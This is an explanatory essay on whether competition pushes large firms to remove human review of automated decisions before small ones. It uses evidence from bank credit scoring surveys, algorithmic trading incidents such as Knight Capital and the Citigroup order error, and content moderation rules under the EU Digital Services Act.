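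In the 2026 survey, third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. Most of these firms therefore seem unable to tell how often a supplier's tool is wrong on their own cases. If they are typical, small firms that copy large ones may be removing review with much less evidence that doing so is safe.

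Surveys of a single kind of decision avoid many of these problems. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, has surveyed banks of very different sizes about lending.

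## Lending: automatic approval at large and small banks

Small-business lending allows the most direct comparison of large and small firms, because banks of every size do it. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), 94% of small US banks and 90% of large ones made such loans in 2021. More large banks than small ones let software approve these loans, and large banks probably started earlier. Many small banks used credit scores too, but most kept a loan officer to make the decision. There is much less evidence on whether competition made a difference.

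### From a credit score to an automatic decision

A credit score is a number that ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Lenders had used scores for credit cards and car loans for decades, but small businesses seemed too varied for the method. *Credit scoring and small business loans* (Feldman, 1997) explains that this changed in the 1990s, when analysts found that the owner's personal credit record predicted well whether the business would repay.

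Berger and Frame (2005), in *Small Business Credit Scoring and Credit Availability*, describe how analysts built the early models. They took a sample of old loans, sorted them into good and bad according to whether the borrower had fallen behind or defaulted, and related the outcome to facts about the owner and the business. They might consider 50 or 60 facts but keep only 8 to 12, because many of them overlapped. A common form of the model is

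ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ,

where p is the chance of default, the x's are the facts, and a and the b's are weights that the analyst estimates from the old loans.

A bank still has to turn p into a decision. Suppose it earns $1,000 on a $25,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses $12,500 if she defaults. It breaks even when p is 1,000 ÷ 13,500, or about 7.4%. The bank can give p to a loan officer, who might approve an applicant at 9% because she has just won a large contract. Or it can remove human review and have the software use the same score to approve everyone below 7.4% and refuse everyone above.

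Some arrangements fall in between. Feldman reports that Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from US lenders, suggested a limited human review for applicants with scores above 660, a full review for those between 620 and 660, and great caution below 620. This resembles exception review, but a person still looked briefly at the strongest applicants.

Barnett Banks reported that credit scoring had cut its processing time from more than three weeks to less than a day, according to Padhi, Woosley and Srinivasan's *Credit Scoring and Small Business Lending in Low- and Moderate-Income Communities*.

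### Which large banks adopted scoring first

In January 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta telephoned 190 of the 200 largest US banking organisations to ask whether they used credit scoring for small-business loans and, if so, when they had started. Ninety-nine answered. *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations* (Akhavein, Frame and White, 2001) used 95 of these responses to study which banks had adopted scoring first. The 95 banks had assets ranging from about $1.4 billion to about $230 billion, so the study compares large banks with very large ones.

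The study's main method was a hazard model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. It estimates the chance that a bank without scoring adopts it in a given year, and how the bank's characteristics affect that chance. In 1995, 9 of the 86 banks that still lacked scoring adopted it, or about 10%. The credit-score company Fair, Isaac introduced its first small-business model that year, and in 1996, 28 of the remaining 77 banks adopted scoring, or 36%. The model also includes the 40 banks that had not adopted scoring by June 1997, because it is informative that they waited at least that long, even if nobody knows when they will adopt it.

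In this version of the study, larger banks adopted sooner. The coefficient on the logarithm of assets was −0.197, meaning a bank with twice the assets waited about 13% less time, or about seven months less at the model's median wait of 4.5 years. The t-statistic was −1.87, just short of significance at the 5% level, so the data are also compatible with almost no effect.

In the abstract of the published version, *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations* (2005), Akhavein, Frame and White attribute earlier adoption to a bank's number of branches rather than its assets. In the 2001 version, the number of branches had no significant effect in the hazard model. The change is not very surprising, because assets and branches had a correlation of 0.80, and 95 banks are too few to separate their effects.

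The number of branches is also a measure of size, and perhaps tracks the number of lending decisions more closely than assets do. A bank with many branches probably receives many small-business applications, while one with large assets may lend mostly to big companies. But the number of branches also reflects how a bank is organised. In both versions, a second statistical model found that banks with fewer separately chartered subsidiaries adopted earlier, which Berger and Frame interpret as centralised banks moving first. Banks with bigger networks did adopt sooner, which loosely supports the size claim, but size may not have been the cause.

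Market concentration had no detectable effect on when banks adopted scoring, with a t-statistic of 0.001 in the 2001 hazard model. This is weaker evidence against the competition claim than it seems, because the paper's rounded figures imply that a typical difference in concentration could have lengthened or shortened the time to adoption by more than a tenth without being detected. Doubling a bank's assets had an effect of about that size.

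The index also measured concentration in the banks' local markets, but scoring let banks lend to distant businesses. Feldman notes that Wells Fargo issued $1.4 billion of preapproved credit lines to small businesses in 1995. By the index, a bank in a town with only one local rival would have looked sheltered from competition even if Wells Fargo was writing to all of that bank's customers.

A more serious limitation is that the study dates when banks adopted scoring, not when they removed human review. Of the 99 banks that answered the survey, 62 used scoring, and 26 of those (41.9%) used scores to approve or reject some applications automatically. According to Padhi and colleagues, most of these 26 banks did so only for loans under $50,000. *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit* (Berger, Frame and Miller, 2002) reports only one bank that did so for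 loans between $100,000 and $250,000. The banks with automatic rules still let staff override some decisions.

### How small banks used the scores

Researchers at first had no comparable data on small banks. In *The Surprising Use of Credit Scoring in Small Business Lending*, Berger, Cowan and Frame (2009) used responses to a 2005 survey from 299 banks with assets of $1 billion or less, which they call community banks. Of these, 138 (46%) used credit scores for business loans under $50,000.

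Eighteen of the 299 community banks (6%) had used scores since 1994 or earlier, compared with 9 of the 95 large banks (9%). Adoption then grew faster at the large banks, reaching 58% by mid-1997, while it reached only about 15% at the community banks by the end of that year.

These comparisons are rough because large banks and community banks mostly used different tools. The survey of large banks asked about scores designed for small businesses. Among the community banks that used scores, 86% relied only on the owner's consumer credit score, which had been available for much longer. A small bank could thus start using scores early without buying anything new.

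The contrast is clearer in how banks used the scores. Berger and colleagues report that only 29 community banks, or 17%, let scores approve or reject applications automatically, compared with about 42% of the large banks that used scoring in 1998. The 17% seems to be a mistake, and the correct share is probably 21%, or 29 out of 138. The 17% comes from dividing 29 by 167, which adds the 29 banks to 138 others that supposedly used scores only as extra information. But 138 is the total number of community banks that used scores, and the two figures also match within each size group, so the 29 appear to have been counted twice.

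With this correction, community banks that used scores were still only half as likely as large ones to decide loans by score alone. Among all banks that answered, including those that didn't use scores, about 10% of community banks and 26% of large banks did this. The community banks also had seven more years to make the change, so the gap at any one date was probably wider.

Size made little difference among the community banks themselves.

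| Bank's assets | Banks surveyed | Used scores | Let scores decide | Share of score users that let them decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 124 | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| $100–500 million | 129 | 56 | 11 | 20% |
| $500 million–$1 billion | 46 | 26 | 6 | 23% |

Berger and colleagues also found no significant difference in 1993 assets between community banks that later adopted scoring and those that did not. The size claim therefore holds better between community banks and the largest banks than among community banks. One possible reason is that even a bank with $800 million in assets makes too few small-business loans for automatic approval to be worthwhile.

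Only 22% of the banks in the 2005 sample replied. They resembled the banks that didn't in size and in how much they lent to small businesses, but banks interested in scoring may have been more willing to answer.

### Automatic approval in 2022

The best recent evidence is the FDIC's *Small Business Lending Survey*, published in 2024. The Census Bureau collected answers from about 1,300 banks, 68% of those it contacted, between June and December 2022. The survey counts a bank as large if it has at least $10 billion in assets, so some of the banks in the 1998 survey of the largest organisations would have counted as small.

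| | Large banks | Small banks |
|---|---|---|
| Use a scoring model to automate lending | 46% | 9% |
| Can automatically approve a $25,000 loan | 28% | 2% |
| Can automatically approve a $250,000 loan | 11% | 1% |
| Can automatically approve a $1 million loan | 1% | 0% |
| Can approve a small, simple loan within one business day | 51% | 29% |
| Consider a loan officer's assessment for most $25,000 loans | 44% | 81% |
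| Decision-makers meet the applicant | 39% | 89% |

The FDIC asked only about models that automate lending, so the 9% does not mean that small banks stopped using scores after 2005. In the same survey, 87% of small banks looked at a personal credit score for most $25,000 loans, compared with 97% of large banks.

The difference between large and small banks almost disappears for big loans, as the break-even rule would suggest. If reviewers prevent a bad loan in 1% of cases, and the bank would lose half of each bad loan, review prevents an average loss of $125 on a $25,000 loan and $5,000 on a $1 million loan. A bank that spends $300 on each review would save money by dropping it for the $25,000 loan. A bank of any size would save money by keeping it for the $1 million loan, even if each review cost $3,000.

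These figures show how many banks can approve a loan automatically, but the survey doesn't show what share of decisions each group makes that way. A bank among the 28% might still send most applications to an officer.

The share of large banks that can approve $25,000 loans automatically may also understate how little human judgement some of them use. While 44% of large banks consider an officer's assessment for most loans of this size, 56% do not, which is twice the share that can approve them automatically. At many large banks, a person may therefore still sign off on small loans but decide almost entirely from the numbers. The survey doesn't show whether this review is nominal or involves a careful check of the applicant's documents.

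The large-bank figure is close to the one from 1998, when about 26% of surveyed large banks decided at least some applications automatically by score. The two surveys covered different banks, and the 1998 survey also counted automatic rejections, so the figures do not establish a trend. Large banks may have automated many more of their decisions since 1998, but there is no sign that most were approving small-business loans automatically by 2022, about 25 years after the technology became common. The FDIC concluded that new technology had not replaced relationship-oriented lending.

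The survey ended in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. Software has since become much better at reading business plans and financial statements, which may let banks automate decisions that used to need a loan officer. The figures are therefore a better guide to which banks removed human review first than to how many do without it today.

### Why small banks kept their loan officers

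The fixed cost of building software is probably not the main obstacle for small banks, because they still lagged large banks long after vendors began selling credit scores. Fair, Isaac built its 1995 model from more than 5,000 loan applications to 17 large banks, so a bank could use its scores without having enough loans to build its own model. According to Feldman, 250 banks were using the company's small-business system by 1997. Berger, Frame and Miller note that vendors typically charged for each score instead of a flat fee, which made scores affordable for banks with few applications. Of the large banks that used scoring in 1998, 87% relied on an outside supplier. Yet 27 years after the Fair, Isaac model went on sale, large banks were still fourteen times as likely as small ones to be able to approve a $25,000 loan automatically.

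A more likely explanation is that human review is worth more at small banks. Economists distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information, such as an officer's impression of how well an owner runs her shop. Soft information is difficult to record on a form or pass on to someone who has never met her. The FDIC found that decision-makers meet applicants at 95% of banks with less than $500 million in assets, and that the share falls steadily with size, to 24% of banks with more than $50 billion. An officer who has met the applicant can correct for a misleading score, whereas one in a distant processing centre may have little information that the software lacks.

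Under the break-even rule, a small bank's reviewer may catch enough errors to be worth keeping however many loans the bank makes. Bank size would then matter mainly because large organisations find soft information harder to use, and only partly because they can spread fixed costs over more loans.

Small banks are also more likely to lend to start-ups, which may have no business credit score and little financial history. A model would probably make more mistakes with these applicants, so a large bank with the same customers might keep its loan officers too. The FDIC compares loans of the same amount, but not loans to similar borrowers, so differences in customers may explain some of the gap between large and small banks.

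Scores can also make human reviewers better at their work. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* reports a randomised trial at a bank that used soft information to lend to small businesses. NextBillion's *Scoring for Access* says that a committee at the bank, BancaMia, looked at each application and could approve it, reject it or refer it to a regional manager. The bank planned to give the committee a credit score as additional information.

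With the scores, committees became more productive, managers had to step in less often, and lending became more profitable. Committee members also worked harder when they knew a score was coming, which is the opposite of what would be expected from automation bias. They may have done so because they expected others to compare their judgement with the score.

A score may therefore give a small bank a reason to keep human review, because it makes each review cheaper or more accurate. But the committee still made the decisions, so the trial cannot show whether the software alone would have done better or worse.

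### Competition from faster lenders

Feldman expected scoring to increase competition for small-business loans. Large banks could now reach distant customers by post, and any firm that could raise money and buy a scoring system could enter the market. He thought this would reduce community banks' profits and suggested that they could concentrate on borrowers who wanted personal contact or did not qualify for a standard loan.

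The later surveys fit this prediction fairly well. Large banks automated small loans while small banks kept meeting their customers, as should happen if competition leads small firms to use human review as a selling point. But the surveys do not show that competition was the reason. Small banks might have kept their officers even without new rivals, because the officers made good decisions.

BNN Bloomberg's *Small business banks still emphasize people over tech, FDIC says* (2024) reports that large banks are more likely to compete with online lenders and credit-card issuers, while small banks are more likely to compete regularly with credit unions. If online lenders mainly attract customers who want a quick answer, large banks lose more business than small banks by keeping a slow review. This would support the claim that competition pushes large firms to remove human review first. The causation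 could also run the other way, because a bank that sells standard loans with fast approval will end up competing with online lenders.

The FDIC's analysis does not settle whether competition pushes banks to automate approval. It compares local market concentration with how far from their branches banks lend, not with whether they automate approval. The FDIC also found that the 20% of banks that do not define their market by their branches, and so presumably face more distant competitors, were no more likely than other banks to automate underwriting.

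Berger, Cowan and Frame had similar data for community banks, including local concentration and the market share of large banks. They used these data to help explain how much each bank lent, but not whether it automatically approved or rejected loans based on credit scores. Someone with access to individual banks' answers could use the same data to look for a link between competition and automatic approval.

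Online lenders are the hardest case for the claim that large firms remove human review first. A new lender can have software approve loans from its first day, while it is still small, so it may never have any human review to remove. Many small firms now apply to such lenders. The FDIC cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 22% of small firms seeking credit had applied to an online lender, compared with 43% to a large bank and 30% to a small one.

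None of the bank surveys includes these lenders. The FDIC's survey covers only FDIC-insured banks with at least one full-service office, according to its technical notes. The surveys leave out the small firms most likely to have automated their decisions, so the claim that large firms remove human review before small ones looks stronger than it would in a survey of all lenders.

An online lender that approves loans automatically may have few employees but decide more applications than many banks. Such a lender is a counterexample to the claim that large firms remove human review before small ones only if size is measured by number of employees. A start-up that uses a vendor's model to decide its first 2,000 applications would be a counterexample whether size is measured by employees or by applications decided. The bank data support the claim for established banks, but not for lenders in general.

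### Loan quality with and without an officer

Whether large banks were reckless to remove human review depends partly on how their automatic decisions turned out. Berger, Frame and Miller compared two types of banks, which they call "rules" and "discretion" banks, that used credit scores for loans under $100,000. Rules banks bought scores from a vendor and used them to set loan terms and automatically approve or reject applications. Discretion banks built their own models and also considered other information. The paper estimates how each type, three years after adopting scoring, differed from banks without it.

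| | "Rules" banks | "Discretion" banks |
|---|---|---|
| Small loans as a share of assets | About twice the average | No significant change |
| Interest rate premium | 0.37 percentage points higher | 1.99 percentage points higher |
| Risk of the loans, as rated by the bank | Higher | Lower |

These results suggest that automatic rules helped banks lend more at low cost, but to riskier borrowers, while loan officers who used scores chose safer ones. Berger and Frame argue that rules could be profitable even with larger credit losses because they saved so much on each application, which is the trade-off in the break-even rule.

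The evidence that automatic approval itself caused the extra lending is weak. Of the three features that define a "rules" bank, only the use of scores to set terms had a significant effect on the amount of lending. *The Effect of Credit Scoring on Small-Business Lending* (Frame, Srinivasan and Woosley, 2001) used the same survey and also found that banks with scoring lent more to small businesses, but could not link the increase to any one feature of their scoring. The risk ratings are also the banks' own estimates, not records of who defaulted.

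Berger, Cowan and Frame's study of community banks measured actual repayment problems, using the share of each bank's business loans that were at least 90 days overdue or on which the bank had stopped counting interest as income. Banks that used credit scores to approve or reject loans automatically had a slightly lower share of such loans than other banks that used scores, and they did not lend significantly more. The difference in problem loans was statistically significant, but it depended on fewer than 30 banks, which may have automated only their easiest decisions.

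Neither study found that automatic approval led to heavy losses, which may be one reason large banks continued to use it. But both studies cover only loans that banks made, so they miss any good borrowers the software refused. A fairer test would randomly assign similar applications to software or an officer, then lend to some of the applicants each refused.

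## Algorithmic trading: human approval of orders

A trading firm can lose a trade by being a few millionths of a second late, so share trading is the most direct test of how competition on speed affects human review. Firms of all sizes that compete on speed trade without human approval of individual orders. In both US shares and German bond futures, newcomers were the first to trade without it, and larger incumbents followed after losing business, though the German newcomer was backed by large banks.

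### How an order reaches the exchange

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to sell a million shares. A trader enters the sale into an order management system, the program that records and tracks orders. An algorithm splits this "parent" order into thousands of small "child" orders to limit how far the sale pushes down the price. A router sends each child order to an exchange, where computers match it with a buyer. At a firm that trades with its own money, software often also makes the initial decision to trade, by predicting prices and creating the orders itself.

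A person has time to approve a parent order, which may take all day to complete, but not the child orders an algorithm splits it into. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), algorithms could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each order, a firm trading at that rate would need more than 10,000 reviewers working at once, and every order would still arrive ten seconds late.

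Firms replaced approval with limits that people set in advance. Software blocks an order that is too large, too far from the current price or beyond the firm's credit limit. Staff also monitor the firm's positions and can halt an algorithm. The algorithm still places child orders automatically, but some systems add exception review by suspending an unusual order until someone releases it.

A manual switch can't stop a faulty algorithm until someone uses it. In an example from the SEC, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. An automatic limit could block the orders before they reached the exchange.

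### The first automated traders in US shares

Automated Trading Desk (ATD) was one of the first firms to let software choose and send its orders. *A Material Political Economy* (MacKenzie, 2016) traces its history. David Whitcomb, a finance professor, and James Hawkes, who taught statistics, founded ATD in 1989 with about $100,000 and two student programmers. They planned to sell their software to large investment managers, but none would be the first to buy it. Whitcomb recalls that the usual answer was "I'd be interested in being your second customer". ATD started trading for itself instead. The large managers' reluctance fits the models in which firms wait for someone else to test an uncertain technology.

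ATD had 23 employees in October 1999 and 68 a few years later, only 14 of whom had jobs that involved trading. In early 2001 it traded about 55 million shares a day at a profit of almost 0.9 cents each, or nearly $500,000 a day. At its peak it bought or sold almost one in ten of the shares traded in the US. ATD was therefore a small firm that made a large number of trading decisions, and it never had human reviewers to remove.

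ATD was a small firm, and at first its software made money only with a large investment bank's cheap access to the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). In a 1990 trial on the exchange, the software earned 1.9 cents a share before costs, but ATD paid the bank a commission of 3 cents a share to pass on its orders. Trading cost the bank itself only about 1.4 cents a share. The two firms then agreed that ATD would pay roughly that cost and the bank would keep about three-quarters of the profit.

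Established traders had reasons to keep people involved. The NYSE assigned each stock a "specialist", a trader who matched buyers with sellers. By 1990 the exchange's systems could in principle execute ATD's orders automatically, but specialists could set their terminals to wait until they pressed "enter". Specialists valued this human review of each order mainly because it let them wait for a moment that suited them. On Nasdaq, the other main US stock market, a rule barred official dealers from using software to update their prices in line with other dealers' prices. When the market moved, ATD's software could buy at a dealer's old price before the dealer's staff changed it.

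New trading venues then took business from the old exchanges. Island, which opened in 1995, executed orders automatically, and ATD soon became a very heavy user. As these venues grew, first Nasdaq and then the NYSE copied their features, and each bought one of the new venues.

US regulators also moved exchanges from pricing shares in fractions of a dollar to pricing them in cents. By April 2001 this had cut the smallest possible gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices from 6.25 cents to one. A dealer who bought 1,000 shares and resold them at the smallest gap now earned $10 instead of $62.50. According to MacKenzie, people could no longer do this work profitably.

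This episode supports the claim that competition pushes firms to remove human review, because dealers replaced people with software once margins no longer covered wages. It does not test whether competition pushes large firms to do so before small ones, since the change affected every dealer at once and MacKenzie does not compare how quickly large and small dealers responded. At least one very large firm, Goldman Sachs, was slow to anticipate the change. It paid $6.5 billion for a firm of NYSE specialists in 2000 and sold its NYSE business for $30 million in 2014.

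There is less evidence on firm size. MacKenzie's history of ATD relies mainly on interviews with Whitcomb and three early employees, along with their letters and files. Large banks may have automated some of their own trading just as early without publicizing it. ATD shows that a firm with few staff could automate first, but not that such firms usually did.

### The contest for German bond futures

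The second case is the competition in the 1990s between two exchanges that traded Bund futures, which are contracts to buy or sell German government bonds on a later date at a price agreed now. At LIFFE in London, brokers shouted and signalled to one another on a trading floor. The Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), a German exchange, had used only computers since it opened in January 1990. LIFFE had launched its Bund future two years before DTB did, and the contract had become LIFFE's biggest.

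*Competition between Exchanges* (Cantillon and Yin, 2010) explains why electronic trading was much cheaper. At DTB, one broker could talk to the client and enter the order. At LIFFE, the order also needed a second broker on the floor and staff to process it by hand. But the floor was better at the time for complex strategies and for trading when prices were moving sharply.

DTB started slowly, but its market share rose to almost 20% within weeks after leading German banks agreed in July 1991 to support trading there. Between 1994 and 1996 other European countries and the US let their firms trade on it directly. By the end of 1997 DTB had drawn level with LIFFE and the two were fighting a price war. DTB went on to win the whole market. LIFFE moved its Bund trading entirely onto computers in August 1998 and its other contracts in 1999.

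The timing is good evidence for the competition claim. LIFFE had used electronic trading outside regular hours since 1989, so it already had the technology. It kept its floor for another nine years and gave it up only when it was losing its most important contract.

The contest is weaker evidence about the effect of firm size. DTB was the newcomer, but seventeen leading German banks had founded it and could send it business. A start-up without such owners might have failed, because traders prefer exchanges where others already trade.

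Cheaper technology was only part of the reason DTB won. Cantillon and Yin used records of 518 trading firms to estimate why each joined one exchange, both or neither. They found that the Bund accounted for only 10–17% of the extra profit from membership, and that DTB attracted more firms that had belonged to neither exchange. Their paper is an unfinished draft, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

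People still made the decision to trade on DTB, where members chose their orders and typed them in. Electronic trading replaced the floor brokers who had carried the orders out.

### Races that last microseconds

Once both sides of the market used computers, firms began to compete on much smaller differences in speed. If the price of US share futures jumps in Chicago, offers to sell related shares in London are briefly too cheap. Fast firms try to buy at the old prices while the firms that made the offers try to cancel them. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive determines whether the trade happens.

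Ordinary market data include only the winners of these races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which also include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data cover 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

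Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, at least 20,000 times as long. The average race was worth about £2, so a human check at the $4 used in earlier examples would have cost more than that even if it were instant.

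In a race, a firm that waits for human approval loses close to 100% of the business at stake (v in the break-even rule), so it has to automate or stay out. This is equally true of a firm with ten employees and one with 100,000, so the races are evidence that competition pushes firms to remove human review, but not that it pushes large firms to do so first.

The top three firms won about 55% of races, and the top six won 82%. This is another case of a few rivals putting each other under extreme pressure. Aquilina and colleagues ranked firms by their part in races, not by staff or assets, so the top firms may not have been large employers.

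The study also comes close to measuring competitive pressure directly. Firms outside the top six made 58% of the offers that were taken in races but took only about 20% of them, so in effect slower firms were paying faster ones. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

Races made up about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, so most trading did not depend on microseconds. But much of the rest is too fast for a person to check. ATD, for example, later handled orders from small investors and had at most about a second to respond. When a pension fund sells shares, someone can still approve the parent order, and human review has in effect moved from each small order to the instruction that creates thousands of them.

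### Giving up automatic checks for speed

Competition on speed can also weaken the automatic limits that replaced human approval. By 2003 ATD was losing money, partly because new rivals were faster, and it set up a team to remove delays from its systems. According to MacKenzie, the team took out automatic risk controls that would have stopped a runaway program. A programmer then swapped a plus sign for a minus sign, and the software began repeatedly doubling its holdings. A trader noticed and pressed the stop button after 52 seconds, by which time the firm had lost $3 million.

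Some brokers went further and offered "naked" access, which saved time by letting customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks on the way. The SEC found that some brokers simply relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, bans brokers from letting orders reach an exchange without first applying limits. With few exceptions, a broker must control those limits itself. It must also review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule does not require a person to approve orders. Its main value is that a broker can no longer win customers by dropping the checks altogether, since its rivals face the same ban.

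The SEC says its first case under the rule was against Knight Capital, a large firm that accounted for about 10% of trading in US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that in July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed Knight's orders, but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that this function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

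When the market opened on 1 August, the old function began filling 212 customer orders repeatedly. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* (2013) reports that Knight sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost over $460 million, and a group of investors had to rescue it.

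Staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. The firm's main monitoring screen relied entirely on people to notice problems, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which spread the fault to them.

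Nobody could have approved these orders one at a time, because Knight was sending about 1,500 a second. But the SEC found that requiring a second person to check the software installation could have averted the whole event. Such a check costs the same however many orders a firm sends, so its cost is part of F, the fixed cost of running safely without review. Knight did not require one, even though large firms can afford it most easily.

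This exposes a weakness in the break-even rule, which assumes that a firm pays F when it stops reviewing decisions. A firm that skips some of the safeguards can remove review for less than F, whatever its volume. Fear of losses did not stop Knight from skipping safeguards, even though its eventual loss was nearly forty times the SEC's $12 million penalty. Knight was preparing for a new NYSE programme that began on the morning of the loss, but the SEC does not say that competition caused the lapse.

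### A trader who overrode the warnings

At the US bank Citigroup, a person approved a mistaken order for $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader in Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares on 2 May 2022, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value.

The trader checked the total in one field, but a data feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

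Automatic controls stopped most of the order, as the table shows.

| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Trader entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Limits that the trader could not override blocked | $248 billion |
| Trading system did not accept | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended after selling began | $163 billion |
| Bank actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The sales coincided with a fall of about 4% in a broad index of European shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, fined the bank a further £33.9 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

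The trader had the authority to stop the order, and the correct total was on the screen. But the bank had made it easy to approve without reading, and the review had become almost nominal. Someone who has to click through hundreds of routine warnings will probably miss an important one.

The same trader was much more useful as a monitor. About ten minutes after the selling began, the trader noticed an unexpected position on a risk screen, found the mistake and cancelled the rest of the order. The trader could do this because the algorithm was spreading the sale over the day. Knight's router was sending orders as fast as it could, so a ten-minute delay would have cost about $100 million at its average rate of loss.

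Other staff did worse. The desk that normally watched such orders had handed the job to another team that morning because of staff leave, and that team did not pass on 284 alerts about large orders. A separate monitoring group sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

Within Citigroup, a large firm, the strength of safeguards varied between offices and over time. Its New York desk had been subject to a hard limit on the total value of such orders since 2013, but the bank had never extended it to London, where the $4 billion limit would have stopped the entire order. During the market turmoil of March 2020, the bank had also loosened another control by raising the threshold for suspending trading in a share from a 5% price move to 15%, and it had not reviewed the change since.

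### Controls at larger and smaller firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) allows a rough comparison by size. The regulator examined ten firms that trade with their own money, including large, medium-sized and small ones. It read the firms' yearly assessments of their own compliance with the algorithmic trading rules and met them to discuss some areas in more detail.

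All ten firms had adequate limits that applied before an order reached the market. The larger firms generally had the most comprehensive self-assessments, while the others scaled theirs to the size of their business, as would be expected if much of the cost of safeguards is fixed. This difference does not show that the larger firms' controls worked better. A long document may describe a weak control, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the firm collapsed.

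Human judgement remained important when firms changed their software. The FCA found that firms introduced algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. At some firms, a senior manager had to approve all changes, even minor ones. Knight lacked this kind of check. Such checks do not slow orders, so competition on speed gives firms little reason to remove them, although competition to launch new strategies sooner might.

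The review also found signs of nominal oversight. Compliance staff at some firms did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge them, and some firms had only a few people to handle a large number of alerts about possible market abuse. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the supplier's testing, and some had a limited understanding of how the supplier had developed them. The FCA does not break these weaknesses down by firm size, and ten firms would be too few for a reliable comparison.

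The review covered ten firms that already traded by algorithm, so it cannot show when any of them ended human approval. With newer AI systems, researchers can observe firms as they decide whether to keep it. So far, few of the UK financial firms in the Bank of England's survey expect to let AI agents trade soon. One likely reason is that a limit can block an order that is too large but cannot detect unsound reasoning behind it. Another is that when an analyst takes a week to make an investment decision, skipping the few minutes of human approval saves little time.

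## Content moderation: automated removal on large and small platforms

Social media platforms make far more decisions than banks do. They compete less on price because most users pay nothing, and slow review loses them less business than it would lose a trading firm because posts usually appear before anyone has checked them. Moderation is therefore a useful test of whether high decision volume alone is enough to end human review. At least one very large platform, TikTok, now automates most of its decisions to restrict posts. Small platforms report too little data to show whether large ones did this first.

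### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a video, software typically compares it with known illegal material, then runs a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that the video breaks the platform's rules. The software removes the video if that probability is above an upper threshold, leaves it up if the probability is below a lower one, and queues anything in between for a human moderator. This is a form of exception review. A user who loses a post can often appeal, and a person may then look at it for the first time.

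The thresholds depend on what mistakes cost the platform. Suppose a review costs c, wrongly removing a video costs W, and leaving up one that breaks the rules costs H. If reviewers make no mistakes, Lonkar's rule for single cases gives both thresholds. Automatic removal is cheaper than review when

p > 1 − c/W,

and leaving the video up unreviewed is cheaper when p < c/H. With a review cost of $0.20, W of $2 and H of $5, the software should remove videos above 90% and leave up those below 4%, and people should review the rest.

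A wrongful removal often costs the user much more than the platform. A shopkeeper who sells through her account could lose a week's income, while the platform loses a little advertising. If W is only $0.50, the upper threshold falls to 60%, and the platform gains by automatically removing videos with up to a 40% chance of being innocent.

Platforms often report how they found a post but not who decided to remove it. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. This figure doesn't show how many of those videos a person checked before removal. Software first flagged 87% of the 9 million videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2019, but YouTube normally sent flagged videos to human reviewers at that time.

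### Duties that depend on a platform's size

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the best source of comparable data. Whenever a hosting service restricts a post or account, it must give the user a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that this statement must indicate whether the service used automated means. The DSA's other duties depend on the service's size.

| Duty | Small platforms | Other platforms | Very large platforms |
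|---|---|---|---|
| Give users a statement of reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offer appeals that software alone does not decide | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send statements to a public database | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish reports on moderation | No | Yearly | Every six months |
| Report the number of moderators by language | No | No | Yes |

A small platform has fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover or assets. A very large one has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and must meet every duty, no matter how few people it employs.

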